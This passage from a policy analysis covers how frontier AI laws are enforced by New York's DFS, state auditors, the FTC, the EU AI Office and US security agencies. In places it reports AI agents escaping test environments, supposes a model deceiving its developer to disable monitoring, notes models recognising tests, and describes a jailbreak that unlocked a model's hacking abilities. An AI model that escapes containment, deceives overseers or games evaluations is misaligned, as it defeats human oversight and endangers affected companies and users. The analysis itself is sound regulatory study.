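DFS has also built up a specialist team before. Kaitlin Asrow, its acting superintendent, previously ran its supervision of virtual-currency companies, a new and technical industry. Asrow (2026) said that the department tripled that team under her leadership and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions, though she was describing her own record (*Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). DFS also already has some reason to follow AI models. In September 2026 it told banks and insurers that powerful new models could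 require them to update their assessments of cyber risk (Law360, *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*).

These skills should transfer well to security. Someone who has examined a bank's defences knows how to check who can reach a sensitive file, whether the alarms work, and whether the incident report matches the logs. Checking how a developer protects its model weights involves many of the same questions. Examiners are also used to handling confidential information and to getting a company to fix a problem without suing it.

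They probably know much less about whether a test for bioweapons capabilities was any good, or whether a model behaved differently because it recognized the test. A bank examiner can compare one bank with hundreds of others and with settled standards, but DIGIT will have perhaps five to ten companies to compare, and experts still disagree about good practice. Its staff could tell fairly easily whether a developer ran the test it promised, but would need outside help to judge whether the test was valid.

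DFS has also missed problems in its own field. It supervised Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, and acknowledged in a later review that it had been short of examiners and needed clearer procedures for escalating problems. Its experience of examining banks is also of limited use with AI developers, because its right to examine banks comes from banking law and the RAISE Act gives it no equivalent right over developers. Unless the legislature changes this, DIGIT's staff will mostly read what companies send them.

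The office is starting late and with few staff. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the act takes effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, will be deputy director. His background suits checking filings, but the office will also need people who have trained or tested large models. WRFA reported that more staff would arrive over the following weeks and months, and that DFS employees with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already helping.

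New York has budgeted $10.4 million for implementation, including computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, the whole sum would pay for 26 people and leave nothing for computer systems. The act makes large developers cover the office's running costs in proportionate shares. Split equally among eight companies, $10.4 million would be $1.3 million each, a negligible expense for any of them. The payments are compulsory, so a developer can't punish the office by withholding money, as it could with a voluntary contribution. DFS is less independent of politicians, since its superintendent answers to the governor. Asrow has also named innovation as one of her three priorities, which could produce a mild form of the conflict that led Congress to split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

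A new state research centre at Binghamton University may supply some of the missing expertise. It has $55 million in donations and capital and will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). More than 80 scientists will contribute. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it can't examine the unreleased models that may pose the greatest risk.

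### Private auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its yearly audits of large developers don't begin until 2028. The auditors can't impose fines, so the Illinois attorney general still has to sue over serious breaches.

An audit could greatly increase the chance of discovering a hidden violation. Suppose a developer skips a test it promised to run. Without an audit, the attorney general would hear about it 5 percent of the time, and half of those cases would succeed, so a $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $25,000. If an auditor found 60 percent of skipped tests and the attorney general learned of them, the expected cost would rise to $300,000. The audit would not add to the expected cost if the finding never reached the attorney general's staff, or if they didn't understand it.

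California's AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would create a public registry of AI auditors at the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors would have to enrol and follow rules on independence, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct. The state would then know who the auditors are, but not whether they are competent. SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to be audited, so a registry alone would not make any of them hire an auditor.

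SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, is more ambitious. In an early version, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered, and certified companies would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. A later draft calls these bodies independent verification organizations and has a new state commission license them. The federal FRONTIER Act would also use licensed verifiers. Supporters argue that private firms can hire experts faster than a government and update their methods without new legislation. The danger is that verifiers compete for customers by being lenient. The legal defence would make leniency more harmful, because a careless certificate could also weaken a victim's claim for compensation.

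There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. A 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in pollution audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that hopes the developer will hire it again next year still has a reason to favor the developer.

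Even a reputable auditor can miss serious problems. Under a 2012 FTC order, the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls every two years. PwC found the controls effective for a period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of its users.

The state therefore has to keep several jobs. It must decide what an audit covers, so that the developer and auditor can't agree to look only at the easy parts. It should also repeat a sample of the auditors' work. Congress created a board to do this for audits of company accounts after the Enron scandal, and its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The inspectors pick some audits because they are riskier, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Checking auditors takes fewer people than checking every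 developer directly, but they need to be just as skilled. And someone with legal power has to act when an audit finds a problem, since an auditor can do little more than report it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The FTC can act against most companies that engage in deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer falsely advertised that it tested its agents only in isolated systems, the FTC would not have to prove that anyone meant to lie.

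The test for unfairness is stricter. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used this test against poor data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC proceed with its case against a hotel group after hackers broke into the group's computer systems three times and obtained details of more than 619,000 payment cards. The FTC could similarly argue that a developer's failure to contain its AI agents was unfair to the people whose data they exposed.

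The FTC has two main ways to compel information. A civil investigative demand supports an inquiry into possible violations, much like a state attorney general's subpoena. An order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act requires companies to answer written questions even if the FTC does not suspect them of anything. These orders are useful for comparing a whole industry, but the process can be slow. The FTC sent them to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. A frontier developer would have replaced its models several times in that period.

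Most FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement that typically lasts 20 years and may require a security programme with outside assessments. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice unless the company broke a specific rule or knew that the FTC had ruled the same conduct unlawful. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting refunds for consumers through the courts. The FTC can still ask a judge for an injunction.

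The penalties become serious when a company breaks an FTC order, at more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, for violating its 2012 order. So the FTC can generally seek large penalties only from a company that it has already caught once.

### The FTC as a regulator of catastrophic risk

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was conducting an industry-wide investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have been the only reason for it. By early December the FTC had apparently not filed a case from the investigation or said publicly which violations it suspected. An earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI, which became public in July 2023, does not seem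 to have led to a complaint either.

The best argument for using the FTC is that it already exists and has authority across the country. The commission could question every American developer, or sue one that lied about its safeguards, without Congress passing a new law on frontier AI. It can also seek a consent order that covers a developer's conduct in all 50 states. Its mission to protect consumers is somewhat relevant too, since a catastrophe would injure them.

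But the unfairness test works poorly for rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $100 million, which an economist would call substantial, but a court might say the injury is not "likely". In a dispute between the FTC and the medical laboratory LabMD, a federal appeals court suggested in 2016 that "likely" does not include something with a low probability. In 2018 the same court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because its requirement of reasonable security was too vague to enforce. An order to keep AI agents adequately contained could have the same defect. The FTC could write more precise instructions, but it would need to know which precautions work.

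The FTC has only about 1,200 employees, who also deal with mergers, scams and privacy, and few of them could evaluate a frontier model. Its independence is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chairman now sits on the administration's Super Intelligence Force. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national AI policy at the expense of American dominance in the technology. If the FTC gave dominance the same priority, it might be slow to act against a leading developer.

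These problems matter much less when a developer has misled its customers. The FTC has decades of experience comparing advertisements with internal documents, and it can show that a company lied about a model's safety without deciding how safe the model should be. It could be especially useful against developers in states that have no frontier AI law.

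## The European Commission's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU AI Act against frontier developers through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer, test its models, order it to change them and fine it. None of the American enforcers can do all of this. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent dozens of requests for information, but it had not fined any developer and had apparently not ordered any to change or withdraw a model.

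### Why the Commission enforces these duties

Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Only the Commission enforces the rules on the general-purpose models that many of those systems use, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service.

Recital 162, an explanatory passage in the Act, justifies this as the best use of expertise at EU level. In November 2023, during the negotiations, the presidency of the Council, where national governments meet, similarly told those governments that rules on general-purpose models would need more centralized oversight. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency also thought that placing the AI Office inside the Commission would make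 the best use of resources.

This seems right, since few people can evaluate a frontier model and 27 national offices would have competed to hire them. Many governments have also been slow to set up their part of the system. All 27 had to name a national contact point by August 2025, but Marcelin found only eight on the Commission's list in March 2026. National authorities also enforce European privacy law, and the one in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. For many big technology companies that country is Ireland, and critics have complained for years about how long its cases take.

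If a central enforcer is slow or timid, nobody else can step in. A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate a model's developer, but it cannot itself fine the developer under these rules.

### One case from complaint to court

Suppose a Belgian company builds accounting software on a model from an American developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. The Belgian engineers discover that the model, working as an agent, has been copying clients' passwords to an outside server.

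Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power over the case, and Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor developers on its own initiative. Article 89 also gives the Belgian company a right to complain because it builds on someone else's model. The complaint can cover any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The developer's own staff can use a separate whistleblower tool, which the office launched along with its new powers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

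A warning could also come from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission selects. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules. That means at least 31 votes, which protects developers from an alert by a single alarmed expert but could delay a warning in an emergency. The Commission may use its powers after an alert but does not have to.

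The office could start with an informal "structured dialogue" and then send a formal request under Article 91. It can demand the documents the Act requires the developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect or misleading answer. If a company ignored a subpoena, an American attorney general would have to ask a court to enforce it, whereas the Commission can fine the company directly.

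If the documents don't settle the matter, the office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the developer might learn what the evaluators were looking for and train the model to pass.

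The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who seems unqualified or biased.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a developer that refuses can be fined. The developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

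Article 93 lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which covers risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports for the most capable models. To make a developer fix a model on safety grounds, the Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern. The power to withdraw a model has no such condition, so withdrawal may be procedurally easier even though it is harsher.

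Developers normally get a chance to respond before the Commission issues an order. Article 94 takes its safeguards from the EU's general law on product checks, which allows at least 10 working days except in urgent cases. If passwords were still leaking, the Commission could rely on its own procedural rules, which let it order interim measures after provisionally finding a violation, including keeping the model off the market. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures and the Commission can't use procedural rules to give itself new powers. Withdrawing a model from the European market also might not stop the developer from using it internally in California.

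### Fines and court review

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for the developer in this example is €300 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30 percent of its turnover.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is much easier to prove than the intent prosecutors would need for a hacking charge. The Belgian case might depend on whether the developer should have tested for this behaviour. The office could investigate that using the developer's own evaluation records.

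Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly everything else the Commission has collected, provided they keep it confidential. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

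The developer can then challenge the fine in court, where EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase it as well as check whether officials followed the procedure. This is a strong protection against mistakes, but it can be very slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the litigation over that fine lasted until 2024, when Intel won.

### What the office has done since August 2026

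Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. He described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. It asked for those summaries and details of how the companies comply with copyright law.

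The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that leading developers were among them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), and the news site Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were too. The figure of 30 companies is therefore a poor guide to how many developers had to answer questions about catastrophic risk.

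The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request made under other parts of the Act, but can be fined for a false answer. Article 91, which covers requests about general-purpose models, doesn't distinguish simple requests from others, and Article 101 allows fines for not answering, so these requests appear to be binding.

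In October the office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen had convened the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss such incidents, as Punto Informatico reported in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

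In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. California's attorney general had already sued OpenAI, so an enforcer with broad powers of its own is not necessarily faster than one that has to go to court. But the Commission had held its powers for only four months, and a state can sue before it has proved its accusations.

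Any case will have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research and development before release. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during a test but do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico. Some lawyers disagree. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks from "development" as well as from release and use. The Council's draft of November 2023 did not mention development in that provision, so legislators seem to have added it deliberately. But Article 55 applies only to models that meet the definition, and developers could argue that an unreleased model does not.

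### What the code of practice changes

Article 55 is short and general. For example, it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run. The voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds most of the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it, but Meta declined to in 2025.

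A developer that doesn't sign the code of practice must still obey the AI Act and persuade the office that its own methods are adequate. The code also gives the office a common standard for judging companies, and California's SB 53 mostly lacks one.

To fine a developer that broke a commitment in the code, the Commission would have to show that the developer also violated the Act, though the broken commitment would be useful evidence. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which would presumably benefit a developer that kept them.

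The code also encourages negotiation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, such dialogues are near the bottom, while a large fine and withdrawal of the model are at the top. Private dialogue could encourage companies to be candid, but outsiders can't tell whether it has fixed a problem or only postponed a decision.

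Even the code leaves a lot to interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on just one of the code's commitments, about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report separates overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. A developer has to describe in its safety framework who does each job. An official can check fairly easily whether it has done so, but it is harder to tell whether the person responsible for assurance would challenge the chief executive.

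### Incidents that developers may not have to report

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition also refers to a malfunction of an AI "system", and the Act distinguishes systems from models, so a lawyer could argue that a model in an internal test is not yet part of a system.

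A developer could therefore conclude that it has nothing to report, even after very alarming events. The code's wider list of incidents binds only companies that choose to sign it. The table shows how the EU definition, the code and the American state laws apply to the same events. The answers are approximate because no court has interpreted any of these texts.

| Event | AI Act's definition | Code of practice | State laws |
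| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies the weights but does nothing visible with them | Probably not reportable | Reportable within 5 days | Not reportable |
| Agents escape from a test and break into a company's servers, but nobody is hurt | Depends on the damage and on whose data they reached | Probably reportable within 5 days | Probably not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to disable monitoring, and engineers stop it in time | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and the developer wasn't testing for such deception |
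| A model's malfunction leads to someone's death | Reportable | Reportable within 10 days | Reportable in some cases, such as loss of control |

Under the narrow definition, the office can demand more information about an incident it has heard of, but the developer first decides whether the incident is serious enough to report. If the developer wrongly decides that it isn't, the office may never learn enough to correct the mistake. The office would also not hear about near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a danger.

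Defenders of the current definition could reply that the office has other sources, including whistleblowers, complaints, the scientific panel and the press. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. But Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it publicly, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. An incident that stays inside a developer's network has no outside victim to reveal it. A duty to report serious near misses would help if it came with examples, since a vague duty could overwhelm the office with trivial reports.

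### Staff and money

The AI Office has more powers than its American counterparts but few specialists. The European Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. About 40 people work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the office is recruiting 40 more people on contracts, which would bring the total to about 165.

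If, for example, 15 developers each released three important models a year, forty specialists would have less than one person-year for each model, and they also have to read safety frameworks, follow up on incidents and prepare legal cases. The workload has also grown because, according to Mondaq, the office now oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own model and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

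Recruitment is difficult because the office needs EU citizens with rare skills who are willing to live in Brussels. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that many European experts move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris. Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot impose fines, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

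The office can buy some expertise. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help evaluating risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It does not seem to publish a separate budget for supervising general-purpose models, so outsiders can't easily tell how many full evaluations it could afford.

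Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the number now working on AI safety there. The office can probably manage a few serious investigations at once, but it would struggle to examine every developer routinely.

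### Whether the office is independent enough

Critics can object that the AI Office promotes the industry it regulates. The Commission itself says the office supports an innovative AI ecosystem so that Europe can gain its social and economic benefits. Only two of the office's six units, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", have names that suggest supervision.

This conflict of missions is less severe because most frontier developers are American. An official who wants European AI to succeed has little reason to protect OpenAI, although the same official might be lenient with Mistral or too harsh with its foreign competitors. The scientific panel can raise an alarm even if the office would prefer it didn't, and judges can cancel a fine that looks like industrial policy. The Commission has also been willing to punish powerful companies. In July 2026, it imposed penalties of €890 million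 on Google under a competition law for digital markets.

Political pressure looks like a greater danger than sympathy for the industry. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could increase tensions. The commissioners who would approve a fine also negotiate with the United States on trade, so they might delay a strong case to protect a tariff deal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups were asking EU leaders in November to support full enforcement, which suggests that the groups did not take it for granted.

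An agency outside the Commission would be better protected from such bargaining. But it would take years to set up, and a small new body might find it harder to stand up to a foreign government. An easier improvement would be to publish the panel's alerts, with secrets removed, and require the Commission to explain any decision not to act on one.

### National security

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act also excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council's 2023 draft listed risks to national security in its definition of systemic risk, but the final definition refers to public security instead.

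This limits what the office can find out. If a foreign intelligence service were trying to steal model weights from a developer in Paris, French counter-intelligence officers might know about it, but the office couldn't make them share that information. It could fine the developer for poor cybersecurity without knowing how capable the attackers were. It would also have no authority over a system that a developer built solely for an army, even if its failure could endanger civilians.

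The exclusion doesn't cover everything that affects national security. A commercial model that can help someone build a weapon still falls under the Act, and its developer must protect the weights from any thief. The office also gets technical support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe. ENISA can help officials understand what such a model could do in an attack, but it does not run spying operations. The office depends on national intelligence services for warnings about particular foreign attackers, and those services choose what to share.

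## Intelligence, defence and export-control agencies

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company withdrew its two most powerful models worldwide. No prosecutor, attorney general or regulator seems to have stopped a frontier model that quickly. Security agencies can act fast because they have wide discretion and judges are reluctant to second-guess them. For the same reasons, outsiders find it hard to tell whether an agency used its power well, or even whether it used it for safety.

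### The case for using security agencies

The best argument for involving these agencies is the risk that foreign states will steal model weights. A foreign intelligence service can bribe a developer's employees, tamper with its hardware and spend years on a single break-in. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, identified 38 ways to steal model weights. They thought developers would probably need the national-security community's help to keep out the most capable states.

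Security agencies also know things that they can't easily tell a civilian inspector. An agency may learn from intercepted messages that hackers are targeting a particular developer, but a public warning could reveal the interception. Testers may also need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has therefore worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test the company's models for such knowledge.

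The last argument for using these agencies is speed. Civil suits take years, and even the European Commission normally has to give a developer at least 10 working days to respond before ordering it to change a model.

These are good reasons to involve security agencies, but not all of them support giving the agencies power to punish developers. A developer is a victim when spies steal its model, and it wants help. If a developer lies about its safeguards or skips a test, the evidence is in its records, and an intelligence service has no special advantage in finding it.

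### Four different roles

Intelligence agencies mainly gather information about foreigners. The CIA has no police or subpoena powers under American law, and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, cannot fine companies. The FBI is an exception because it does both counter-intelligence and ordinary police work.

Defence departments are customers of AI developers, so they can require good security in a contract and cancel it if the developer falls short. But they also want the product to do what they ask, and may see a safeguard as a defect.

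Export-control officials decide whether a company may send sensitive technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this. Like a regulator, it issues licences and penalties, but its rules mostly govern who can obtain a technology. An unsafe model that only Americans use is largely outside its remit.

Technical testers measure what a model can do and how easily someone can get around its safeguards. The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, and neither can punish a developer.

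### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Five days earlier, six technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Trump calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

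Clayton has led a regulator, a prosecutor's office and the intelligence community. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

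Trump's announcement of the Force, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, says that it will coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead and its dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The announcement doesn't mention any enforcement powers. By mid-October the White House had not released detailed information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so most of what outsiders know about the charter comes from the press.

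Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the charter. Officials said the Force would treat industry as the main manager of AI risks. It will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements "under existing authorities". It will also consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government. Its report is due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The president can extend the Force's work or hand its functions to an agency.

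None of these accounts mentions a power for the Force to demand documents, inspect a developer or impose a fine. Such powers over private companies have to come from a statute, so a president can't create them just by announcing a task force. But several members run departments that already have strong powers, so the Force could influence how those departments use them. The Force doesn't seem to have published any findings or recommendations by early December.

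Democrats in Congress have criticized the Force for this lack of authority. Representative Lori Trahan said it had no durable strategy that Congress had authorized. A temporary task force could still be useful if it persuaded Congress to create a federal reporting duty.

### Powers that already exist

The federal government has four main ways to pressure a developer on national security grounds, none of which Congress designed to supervise frontier AI.

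| Power | Trigger | Target | Sanction | Court review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act) | Commerce decides that an export needs a licence, and can tell a single company by letter | Anyone who exports the technology or releases it to a foreigner in the United States | Fines, loss of export privileges, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations | Very limited, because the act excludes the usual grounds for challenging an agency |
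| Defense Production Act | The president decides that national defence needs a product or information | Companies in the United States | Court orders, and up to $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful violations | Available, though courts usually defer to the president |
| Emergency economic powers | The president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Frozen assets, fines, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations | Available, but the government can show the judge secret evidence |
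| Exclusion from government supply | A department head finds a supply-chain risk | Suppliers to the government and its contractors | Loss of government business | Different courts for different statutes |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept and prioritize contracts for national defence. That power is of little use for stopping a dangerous model, since it is meant to get companies to supply things. The act's power to collect information is more relevant. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they secured the weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A future president could restore the reporting duty without a new law, but a successor could abolish it just as easily, and Congress has to renew most of the act's powers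 periodically.

Emergency economic powers are the basis of most American sanctions. The Treasury has used them to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so they can cover services as well as physical goods. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Congress exempted "informational materials", a category that may include a model's answers. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. The powers also require a foreign connection, which would be missing if an American company's model accidentally damaged an American hospital.

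### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a publicly released version with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department ordered the company by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic.

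The government's order led Anthropic to withdraw both models for everyone, although it did not require the company to cut off Americans. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

Officials were apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon told the government it had found one that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about what happened next and how serious the problem was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the demonstration exposed a few minor vulnerabilities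 that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

Outsiders cannot settle this because the letter did not give specific details. Anthropic complained that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It said companies would have to stop releasing new models altogether if they had to withdraw a model over such a narrow flaw (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, 2026).

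The legal basis was also doubtful. BIS had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

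Users of Fable send it prompts and get answers but never receive its weights, so their use may not count as an export. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules on exports to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

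Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority plausible. Some answers might be controlled technology if they helped to build tools for cyberattacks. But that would justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which they have not traditionally covered.

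No court seems to have resolved these questions. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, after 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, look for and deal with security problems, and help write standards for later models.

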